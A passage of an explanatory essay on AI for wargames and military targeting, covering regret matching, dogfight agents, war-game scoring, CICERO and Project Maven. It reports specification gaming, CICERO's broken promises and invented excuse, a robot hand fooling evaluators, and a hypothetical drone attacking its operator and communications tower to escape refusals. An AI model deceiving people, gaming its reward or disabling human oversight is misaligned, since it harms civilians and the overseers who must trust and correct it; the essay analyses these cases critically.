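Poker programs face a different problem because predictable players lose. If a player bets only with good cards, opponents soon learn to fold, so a good strategy has to mix its actions at random in the right proportions. Regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, is a simple way to find those proportions.

Suppose an attacker chooses between port A, worth 3, and port B, worth 1. A defender can guard only one of them, and an attack on a guarded port earns nothing. This is a zero-sum game, because whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. Each side starts by choosing A half the time, and after each round it does the following:

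1. It works out what each action would have earned against the other side's current mix.
2. It subtracts what its own mix earned. The difference is its regret for not having taken that action.
3. It adds this to a running total for the action.
4. In the next round it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals and ignores negative ones. If no total is positive, it returns to 50/50.

In round 1, an attack on A earns 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 on average, because the defender leaves A unguarded half the time. An attack on B earns 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The attacker's half-and-half mix earns 1, so its regret is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The defender would have lost 0.5 by always guarding A and 1.5 by always guarding B. Its own mix lost 1, so its regrets are also +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. For both sides, only A has a positive total regret, so in round 2 the attacker always attacks A and the defender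 always guards it.

| Round | Chance of attacking A | Chance of guarding A | Attacker's totals afterwards (A, B) | Defender's totals afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | +0.5, +0.5 | +0.5, −3.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0, +1 | +0.5, −4.5 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | −1, +1 | +0.5, −3.5 |

The attacker gets nothing in round 2 and regrets not attacking B, so by round 4 it attacks only B. The defender keeps guarding A until round 8, but each attack on B adds 1 to the defender's total for guarding B. In round 9 the defender splits its guard evenly, and in round 10 it guards only B, which makes A the better target again.

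Over the first 11 rounds, the attacker chooses A 18% of the time and the defender guards A 73% of the time. The choices keep swinging, but with more rounds these averages approach 25% and 75%.

Algebra gives the same answer. If the attacker chooses A with probability p, it earns 1 − p on average when the defender guards A and 3p when the defender guards B. The defender cannot gain by switching when these are equal, so 1 − p = 3p and p is 0.25. If the defender guards A with probability q, an attack on A earns 3(1 − q) on average and an attack on B earns q. These are equal when q is 0.75, and the attacker then earns 0.75 on average whichever port it chooses. The more valuable port is attacked less often because the defender usually guards it.

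Poker requires many such decisions in a row. The best poker programs use various forms of counterfactual regret minimisation, which keeps a separate set of totals for each situation a player can recognise. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, used this method to prepare an overall strategy and then calculated finer details during play. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. The result showed that a program that had not studied records of human play could bluff, and cope with bluffing, better than experts.

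In the port example, guarding A 75% of the time guarantees the defender an average loss of at most 0.75, even if the attacker knows the plan. Such guarantees hold in two-player zero-sum games, but generally not in games with more players or in games where rivals can also gain by cooperating, such as Diplomacy, which Meta's program CICERO plays. The method can still work without the guarantee, at least in poker, where Pluribus, a 2019 program by Brown and Sandholm, beat professionals in six-player games.

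The guarantee also doesn't apply to a crisis between nuclear powers, because both sides can lose everything and other governments are involved. A program that treats such a crisis as zero-sum will count any harm to the enemy as a gain, even if the harm provokes a war that destroys both countries.

### Dogfights in a simulator and in the air

In August 2020 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. The program showed real skill, but the simulator helped by giving it the exact position and speed of the enemy aircraft, which a real fighter has to estimate from its sensors. The fights allowed only guns, and the program often won by shooting head-on at close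 range, which training rules forbid human pilots to do because of the risk of collision.

DARPA and the US Air Force then put AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, and first flew them in December 2022. In September 2023 an agent flew the aircraft in a practice dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within about 600 metres of each other. DARPA announced this in April 2024 without saying who won. The team had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights.

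The X-62A flights are much better evidence than the 2020 contest that skills learned in a simulator can carry over to real flight. Agents trained in simulation controlled a real fighter close to another one, and the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfight. The flights also show that this took a lot of correction. They do not show that an agent would win a real fight with missiles and jamming against an enemy who ignores the agent's safety rules.

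### Programs that play wargames

DARPA's Gamebreaker project, which began in 2020, paid companies to apply AI to existing strategy video games. The teams had to measure how well each game was balanced, meaning whether each side had a fair chance, and find what would upset that balance. DARPA funded the work because it hoped the same methods might later find an advantage in a real conflict.

Chinese researchers have held contests between people and wargame programs since at least 2017. That year, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences beat human players at one wargame by seven games to one, according to Elsa Kania, an American analyst of China's armed forces. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an "AI commander" for large simulated campaigns and had confined it to the laboratory. Neither report shows that China's military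 has put such a program in command of real forces.

The Pentagon's plans have become more ambitious. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, listed a simulation project named Ender's Foundry among the seven projects that open its new AI strategy. The name seems to come from *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy commands a real fleet while believing the battle is simulated. The department wants better AI-enabled simulations, and faster feedback between simulation, development and operations, to stay ahead of enemies that use AI. The memo requires a first demonstration within six months, but it describes the project in a single sentence and does not specify what the simulations will train or how they will be tested.

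The Marine Corps' university plans to hold an online tournament called "Mindgame" from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, in which people play against an AI opponent. One scenario is a fight between aircraft carrier groups and the other involves drone swarms, according to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026). The tournament uses a professional edition of Command, a commercial wargame. The Marine Corps' warfighting laboratory has used Command since 2020 to simulate modern warfare and produce figures for planning future forces, according to Marine Corps Gazette's *Wargaming with Command Professional Edition* (2021).

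The opponent comes from Strategy Robot, a company Sandholm founded to apply game theory to defence. The organisers claim that it anticipates what people will do and changes its plan during the game, according to the announcement quoted in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026). It has yet to play its first tournament game. The organisers also call the tournament a step towards bringing "Super Intelligence" into wargaming, but Harper explains that "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

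The final standings will not show how often people beat the machine. Players must complete at least five games in each scenario and may play more if enough software licences are available, but only their five best scores count. Someone who plays 20 games of one scenario, scoring 80 in five and 20 in the rest, averages 35, but the tournament will count 80. This is a fair way to reward improvement, and repeated attempts may reveal how to beat the AI. To compare human and machine skill, the university would have to publish the results of every game.

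### A language model plays Russia

George Mason University's National Security Institute wanted an AI opponent that would behave like a particular government, whereas Strategy Robot's plays to win. In November 2025 the institute held a war game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries, as Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary*. It used an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT, which Wolfe calls 4.0, and did not train it on the game. The institute wrote a long prompt that assigned weights to Russian priorities and institutions and penalised escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest in Russia.

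The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in waters near Svalbard where Norway has exclusive economic rights. Over five turns, ChatGPT kept up the pressure without open war. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT answered with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on Arctic oil exports, staged video and secret underwater operations. The response split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared a public relations defeat.

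Wolfe concludes that the AI played a coherent and useful adversary. The players and four outside experts on Russia agreed that much of its behaviour resembled Russian practice, but the experts found it too logical and measured. The AI never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate move. Wolfe says the escalation penalty is one likely cause, so the game is weak evidence that ChatGPT would be cautious without it. Some participants felt that the AI applied pressure whatever NATO did. The instruction allowed small changes, such as adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight after NATO used force, but these made little difference to the AI's behaviour.

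It also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and it justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a maritime safety treaty that does not provide for such zones. Latvia's attaché noticed the second error during play. In a real planning session, an officer who didn't know the treaty might have spent time preparing a reply to a legal argument that had no basis.

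Wolfe's proposed improvements resemble what RAND did 40 years earlier. She wants the next version to have a defined objective, a profile of the leader's temperament and a record of the options it rejected. RAND's analysts began each Ivan with an essay on temperament, and anyone could trace an Ivan's decision through the tables. ChatGPT can handle situations that no analyst wrote a rule for, but its explanations tended to describe what a move achieved instead of why ChatGPT chose it.

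No human team played Russia for comparison, so the game cannot show whether the AI was better or worse than the experts it might replace. An ordinary language model was still able to keep experienced officers busy with plausible dilemmas, which may be enough for teaching. Using such a model to predict what Russia will do would require comparing its choices with real Russian decisions.

### Why skill in a simulator may fail outside it

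AlphaGo trained on the same game that it later played against Lee. A combat simulator is only someone's model of war, and an agent that trains in it learns to win in the model. In the two-port example, suppose the designer has undervalued port B, which is really worth 2. A defender who still guards A 75% of the time loses 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 on average when the attacker chooses B. The right plan is to guard A 60% of the time, which limits the average loss to 1.2. More training would not correct the defender's plan, because it is already optimal for the values the designer chose.

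Real combat models can have much larger errors. Davis and colleagues thought it possible that Soviet planners expected their armies to advance, in the first days of a European war, five to ten times as fast as the best American models predicted. They also warned that learning from experience can make a wrong model worse. For example, a program might calculate an army's speed only from how far it outnumbers the enemy. If the army then doesn't move for several days, the program may start to predict that armies hardly move at all. But the army might have stalled because the defenders have enough troops to hold a continuous line, in which case the attack could succeed as soon as the line thins.

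The real opponent may also differ from the one modelled in training. An agent that trains by self-play meets only the strategies that its training partners find, and can be helpless against an unusual one. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. He slowly encircled its stones, using a tactic that another program had discovered by searching for weaknesses. A human expert would have seen the danger easily. If this can happen in Go, where the rules are complete and never change, it can happen to a military agent facing an enemy who is trying to surprise it.

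To narrow the gap, engineers can vary the simulator's physics, sensors and enemy forces during training so that the agent cannot rely on one version of the world. They can also add opponents trained to exploit its weaknesses, as in AlphaStar's league. They can then test the agent on real equipment, as the X-62A team did with a safety pilot ready to take the controls.

These methods work best for tasks that people can repeat safely, such as flying or finding a route. Hardly any of them can check whether an agent correctly predicts when a government will use nuclear weapons. RAND's analysts had no superpower war to compare their Ivans with, and self-play would not have given them one. Two agents could play a nuclear crisis a billion times and become very good at it, but the point at which each simulated government gives way would still be a designer's guess.

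## How a game's scoring can reward harmful strategies

One of the main arguments against training AI on war games concerns their scoring. The game's designer decides what counts as doing well, and training adjusts the agent towards whatever raises its score. But the score leaves out things that matter in a real war. If the agent can gain points by sacrificing one of those things, the best-scoring strategy will sacrifice it, even if the agent is working properly and has no intention of causing harm.

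Every score leaves something out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that an incomplete specification is not inherently unsafe, since the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. For example, an agent fighting in an empty desert can't kill civilians, whatever its score rewards, but the same agent with the same score could kill many in a city.

### What war games count

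In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues published the scoring for TigerClaw, a US Army research scenario in which a Blue force must cross a dry riverbed and defeat a Red force. They built the scenario in both a modified StarCraft II and a military simulator called OpSim. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) also uses TigerClaw and adds a scenario on a map called NTC.

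| Scenario | Points gained | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| TigerClaw, StarCraft II | 10 for each unit that crosses the riverbed, 10 for each enemy unit destroyed | 10 for retreating across it, 10 for each own unit destroyed |
| TigerClaw, OpSim | 0.5 for damaging an enemy unit, 1 for destroying it | 0.5 and 1 for the same harm to an own unit, plus 0.01 per kilometre from the goal at every step |
| NTC | 10 for each enemy unit destroyed | 10 for each own unit destroyed |

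These scores cover losses and ground. They leave out civilians, allies and whatever happens after the game ends, and they give neither side points for settling. The OpSim agent had no way to settle, since its actions include moving, halting, firing and calling for fire, but not offering a ceasefire. In the StarCraft version, Red either followed a script or launched an all-out attack, so the agent could not learn what happens when an enemy is willing to stop. OpSim also deducts points for distance from the goal, which penalizes waiting. A unit waiting 10 km from its goal loses the agent 0.1 points a step, so waiting ten steps lowers the score as much as losing a unit.

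Agents respond strongly to what the score includes. The trained OpSim commander cut Blue's average losses to 0.4 units, from about 4 under a commander that followed rules written by military experts, and raised Red's from 5.4 to 8.4. It did this by using only its tank and fighting infantry companies in combat and keeping weaker units out of the way. The score gave it no comparable reward for protecting a village.

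Designers deliberately use scoring to shape strategy. The NTC scenario gives no points for ground because its designers wanted Blue to defend. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) describes combat agents trained under several scores, including a "Defensive" one that favours preserving the agent's own strength and a "Kill" one that rewards damaging the enemy regardless of the balance of forces.

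### Strike or hold

A small invented game shows how an omission can change a decision. An agent can strike an enemy base or hold its position. A strike has a 60% chance of success. A successful strike earns 10 points, a failed strike earns nothing, and holding always earns 4. Striking earns 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average, so a well-trained agent strikes.

Now suppose that a strike, successful or not, has a 20% chance of starting a wider war, and that the designer deducts C points when this happens. Striking is then worth 6 − 0.2C points on average. Holding is better when 6 − 0.2C is less than 4, so C must be more than 10.

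| Cost of a wider war (C) | Average score for striking | Score for holding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left out) | 6 | 4 | Strike |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Strike |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | Hold |
| 100 | −14 | 4 | Hold |

A designer who includes a wider war in the scoring but sets its penalty, C, at 5 gets the same behaviour from the agent as one who leaves it out. The probability of a wider war matters just as much. If the simulator sets it at 5% instead of 20%, C has to exceed 40 before the agent holds.

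Even a correctly set penalty for retaliation has no effect if the game ends before the enemy retaliates. Suppose the game lasts five turns, the agent strikes on the fifth, and the enemy would retaliate on the sixth. The penalty C is never subtracted from the agent's score, so striking is worth 6 whether C is 20 or 20 million. If the agent can choose when to strike, it may learn to behave well for four turns and attack on the last.

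Black and Darken (2024), in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in the hexagon game Atlatl and gave them a 25-point bonus at the end of each game, which their research had shown discouraged units from moving into enemy range on the last turn. The rest of their formula suggests why units might make such moves. It counts a losing exchange as zero rather than a negative number, so losses lower the agent's score mainly by reducing its later rewards, and on the last turn there are no later rewards to reduce.

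Discounting can have a similar effect in a longer game. Black and Darken used a discount factor (γ) of 0.93, so a penalty 30 steps away counts for about 11% of its size. If the wider war in the example came 30 steps after the strike, C would have to exceed about 88, not 10, for the agent to hold rather than strike. A designer can raise γ, run the game for longer or penalize the agent for the situation it leaves behind. The last two require a model of how the enemy retaliates, which the designer again has to guess.

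### Boats, blocks and tanks

Specification gaming is earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

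In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) reported that they had collected around 60 examples of agents earning rewards without doing the intended task. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Other agents in the collection exploited errors in a simulator, such as a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. In a military example, an agent trained by Goecks and colleagues found that it could drive armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable.

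Krakovna and colleagues explain that better training doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse, because a stronger algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gave agents a visible reward and used a separate measure of what the designers wanted. Two standard learning algorithms learned to earn the reward but did badly on the other measure in the specification tests. Researchers are still building tests for this kind of behaviour, including *CheatBench* (2026).

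Anyone watching the boat could see that it was failing, because it was on fire and going in circles. A war-game agent that strikes too readily would be harder to catch, because to an observer it would appear to be playing well.

### CICERO and its promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of a map. They negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nothing binds them to their promises. Meta's CICERO played 40 online games in 2022 against 82 people who had not been told they were facing an AI in those games. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%.

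In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how CICERO worked. A language model learned to negotiate from about 40,000 human games containing nearly 13 million messages. A separate planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose CICERO's own. It judged positions with the help of self-play, which penalised departures from human behaviour. Before each message, the planner gave the language model the moves it had chosen for CICERO and the moves it aimed to get from the recipient, and the model wrote a message consistent with them. To train the model to do this, the researchers labelled human messages with likely moves, using a predictor trained only on exchanges in which the players seemed truthful.

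Filters then removed unsuitable messages. One favoured honesty by blocking messages that contradicted CICERO's plan, and caught 65% of them in a test. Another favoured secrecy by blocking messages that would make the plan less likely to succeed, such as one warning a neighbour of an attack. CICERO's makers described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but admitted that it sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans.

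Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through records of the games and disagreed. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England protection if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. It also agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon after proposed to Germany that they attack England. After a ten-minute technical failure, it explained its absence by telling a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

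These examples show that CICERO deceived people, at least under Park and colleagues' definition, which is based on behaviour and does not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals. They don't show how often it did so. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports later games in which players marked the messages they thought were lies, and concludes that CICERO was less deceptive and less persuasive than its reputation suggests. Park and colleagues call the North Sea plot premeditated because the promise to England came after the deal with Germany. That fits the order of events, but CICERO did not model how its messages would affect a relationship later in the game, so a deliberate, long-term deception seems unlikely.

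It is also unclear how much of the deception came from the scoring. The language model had learned from people who lie to each other as part of the game, and the girlfriend remark was probably imitation. Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* reports that earlier, more deceptive versions played badly, and that CICERO improved when the researchers added filters to make it lie less. Players who lie all the time run out of allies. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), however, attributes the deception to a game that punishes players for revealing hostile plans. Both explanations may be right, since a player can do well in Diplomacy by keeping most promises and breaking a few at the right moment. CICERO is good evidence that a system designed to be honest can still deceive, but weaker evidence that rewards taught it to.

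### The "rogue drone" that never flew

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated test. In his account, a drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to attack, so the drone killed the operator. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to communicate with it.

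An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence for the original story and could not trace the thought experiment, though it could not check every simulation that the Air Force and its partners might have run.

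Hamilton said nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. It may be, but only in a badly designed simulation. The designers would have had to make the operator and the tower possible targets, let the drone fire at them without permission, and let it keep attacking missile sites once nobody could refuse permission. The story is a good illustration of the argument about scoring, but it is not evidence for it.

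### Changing the score, the rules or the game

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for the harm. Goecks and colleagues found that their agents would sacrifice their own units if that raised the final score. They added penalties for losses, but found these hard to balance against the agent's other goals. In TigerClaw, for example, if three units cross the riverbed and the enemy destroys two of them, the agent gains 30 points and loses 20, so crossing raises its score by 10. If the penalty is doubled, the same crossing lowers the score by 10, and the agent may then refuse to cross at all. The designer cannot tell from either score which behaviour a good commander would prefer. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a mathematical study, finds a more general tension between using rewards to specify a narrow task and making an AI system respect human values.

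An agent also learns nothing from a penalty for an event that never occurs in its training. The OpSim commander trained on 212,000 simulated battles. If one battle in a million led to nuclear war, there would be roughly an 81% chance that training included no nuclear war, in which case the size of the penalty would make no difference.

A hard constraint forbids an action outright. The War Zone asked why the drone in Hamilton's story merely lost points for attacking its own side, when the designers could have blocked such attacks, for example by fencing off areas on the map. In the strike-or-hold game, a ban on striking has the same effect as an infinite C, and the designer does not have to choose a number for the harm of war. But constraints work best on actions that someone can list beforehand. A rule against bombing hospitals does not stop an agent from bombing the power station that supplies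 one. The software also has to enforce the constraint, which it failed to do when the armoured vehicles crossed terrain that was supposed to be impassable.

Designers can also change the game so that both sides gain from stopping. Suppose the strike-or-hold agent can offer a settlement that earns 7 points if the enemy keeps to it and nothing if the enemy cheats. If the score leaves out the cost of wider war, C, settling beats striking only when the enemy is at least 86% likely to keep its word. If C is 10, the threshold falls to 57%. An option to settle therefore works better when the score includes the cost of wider war, but the enemy must still be likely enough to keep its word.

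Games with shared gains are harder to train for because they lack the guarantees of two-player zero-sum games. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that agents that practise only with each other may develop habits that people do not share. One of their earlier agents was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but played poorly with several humans. A game that allows cooperation can also still reward harmful strategies. Diplomacy players need allies, but the final score rewards them for holding territory, including territory taken from an ally.

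People can review an agent's strategies before anyone relies on them. Goecks and colleagues warn that designers often miss exploits during training and find them only by carefully inspecting the finished agent, and they wanted better tools for displaying an agent's plans. Inspection may not work for some strategies, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that systems that coordinate drone swarms may be completely opaque to people. Reviewers can also be fooled. When human evaluators trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

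Reviewers can judge an agent better by a measure it was not trained to raise. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a test of language models making military decisions, separately counts how often the models choose civilian targets. Reviewers could run the same check on a war-game agent if the simulator includes civilians. Trained agents may also help reviewers. *Should I Trust You* (2025) uses CICERO's position evaluator to flag offers in Diplomacy that look too good to be true.

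### Aims that end with the game

A simple reply to the whole argument is that an agent trained only to play a game has no aims outside it. Black and Darken's Atlatl agent, for example, has seven choices for each unit, one for each neighbouring hexagon and one for doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues accept part of this reply. They write that it does not matter whether an agent wins through a loophole if researchers only want to know how well an algorithm learns.

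The reply is convincing for AlphaGo, Libratus, AlphaStar and the combat agents in Atlatl and TigerClaw, as long as they stay in their games. It mostly holds for CICERO too. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* notes that the Diplomacy-playing system would need substantial rebuilding to work outside its game, although the method used to build it would work for other kinds of conversation. The reply does not cover a general-purpose language model trained on war games, because the same model can also write emails, computer code and military orders. Experiments are needed to test whether its behaviour in the game would spread to those tasks.

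The reply also doesn't cover people who take a narrow agent's advice. Goecks and colleagues trained their agent in OpSim, a planning tool that connects to the command software US Army headquarters use, as a step towards helping commanders. Suppose an officer asks such an agent for a plan to take a town, and it proposes the route with the fewest expected losses, which runs through a crowded neighbourhood. If the officer follows the plan, soldiers will fight in that neighbourhood, even though the agent has no aims beyond its simulator.

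## AI for planning and targeting since 2017

The agents trained in OpSim and Atlatl were research projects, but armed forces use other AI systems to support decisions in war. These systems were first used to spot objects in drone video and now cover nearly every step between filming a target and bombing it. People still approve the strikes, but the value of their approval depends largely on whether they have the time and information to notice when the software is wrong.

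### From a camera to a strike

Suppose an army is looking for a rocket launcher mounted on a lorry somewhere in a town. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the US military's main targeting software would help, and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes the work of the people around it. The order can vary, but the search would go roughly like this:

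1. **Sensor data.** Drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals feed into a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. **Detection.** Computer-vision software, which labels objects in images, draws a yellow box around a lorry that looks like the launcher.
3. **Fusion.** The map shows the box beside other reports from the same place, such as a radio signal.
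4. **Nomination.** An analyst checks the label and either rejects it or puts the lorry forward as a target.
5. **Option.** The software ranks the aircraft and guns that could hit the lorry by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an officer picks one.
6. **Legal review.** Staff remove targets that the laws of war protect. A military lawyer may advise on whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive.
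7. **Approval.** The request goes up the chain of command to someone with the authority to grant it.
8. **Strike.** A crew or artillery unit attacks, and analysts study new images to assess the damage.

People can stop a mistake at nomination, at the choice of weapon, at legal review and at approval. If the person at each stage looks at the evidence afresh and independently catches half of all errors, only about 6% of errors get past all four. But the lawyer and the commander may rely on the label that the analyst confirmed. If all four people catch the same half of the errors, the other half get through.

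The time available depends on the target, since a launcher may drive off in minutes while a bunker will still be there next week. According to Probasco, army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people made all these decisions and three of them had to look at each target, each person would have an average of 24 seconds per target, though some targets are easy to dismiss.

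### Project Maven becomes the Maven Smart System

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, proposed having AI review the footage first. Lawfare reports that one of his colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos, and that the model could put a white dot on the screen when a particular kind of object appeared. This impressed the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, who approved Project Maven in April 2017. The team fielded algorithms by the end of the year. A week into combat trials, the algorithms identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

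Google, an early partner in Project Maven, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor, and its software grew into the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps shaped the system through an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. Developers delivered changes every 90 days and soldiers tested them, eventually with live rounds against practice targets. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it.

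Probasco reports that the corps, using roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a celebrated American targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. However, this compares an exercise with a war, and it measures staff rather than mistakes. In reported tests, Maven's software correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the corps. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no newer accuracy figures.

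Maven has spread quickly all the same. Every US regional command now uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, but this relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon on 9 March 2026 to make Maven a programme of record, which means a permanent place in the budget. The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion in 2027 for Maven and a related battle-management system.

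Maven also includes a language model, which so far has been Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over the terms of its use. Palantir's demonstrations show an analyst typing a question about the battlefield and receiving information and proposed courses of action. An anonymous official at the agency that produced Maven's computer-vision models told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times faster. CSIS repeats the claim without citing any measurements.

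### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the most disputed case. A system called Gospel recommended buildings to attack, and one called Lavender searched data on Gaza's residents for suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that a sample check found that about 10% of these marks were wrong. They said officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

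The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender marked about 3,700 people wrongly. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably incorrect (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

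A commander's choice of cut-off score can matter more than the quality of the algorithm. Suppose software scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be fighters. With a cut-off of 90, it lists 1,000 people, of whom 5% (50) are civilians. With a cut-off of 70, the same software lists 5,000 people, of whom 20% (1,000) are civilians. Lowering the cut-off makes the list five times longer and puts 20 times as many civilians on it.

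If the officers' account of 20-second reviews is right, the hurry was also partly a choice, because an army at war can find enough officers to do longer reviews. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or a month of eight-hour days for 26 officers. Ten minutes is 30 times longer than the reviews the officers described, though it may still not be enough to establish who someone is.

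### Planning tools and the "AI-first" strategy

Maven mostly helps with individual targets, but in 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit commissioned Thunderforge from the company Scale AI to help plan whole campaigns. In the company blog post *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say that American operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. They want AI agents to test plans overnight in thousands of simulations.

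They describe this as something the agents "will be designed" to do, so it is a goal, not a result. Such tests would also inherit the simulator's errors, as self-play does. If every run gives the enemy 200 missiles when it really has 400, thousands more runs will not reveal the mistake.

Tadross and Jonker would also move commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where commanders would set the aims and direct the agents instead of reviewing every piece of data. They argue that this does not surrender human control. That is reasonable for a plan written in peacetime, because staff can read it before anyone acts on it. The argument is weaker for the "living plans" they propose, which would keep changing as a battle changes.

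Most military use of AI is more ordinary. GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, gives the Pentagon's staff access to commercial language models. The Pentagon's AI office reports that more than 1.6 million people used it in its first six months (CDAO, 2026), about half of the department's three million personnel. Users can also build their own agents, and made more than 103,000 in under five weeks, according to TechRadar's *Le Pentagone déploie plus de 20 000 agents IA par semaine*. Many of the most popular agents write after-action reports or go through financial documents. All the agents together ran about 180,000 sessions a week, fewer than two per agent, so a large share probably sat idle.

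In its memo of January 2026, the Department of War combined these separate efforts into one programme and ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". Its seven leading projects include GenAI.mil, Ender's Foundry and Swarm Forge, which is meant to find new ways of fighting with AI. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years. Agent Network covers decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

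The memo's incentives all favour speed. Project leaders report progress every month, and the AI office has to measure how fast they deploy. Exercises without meaningful use of AI face a funding review. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department reasons that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

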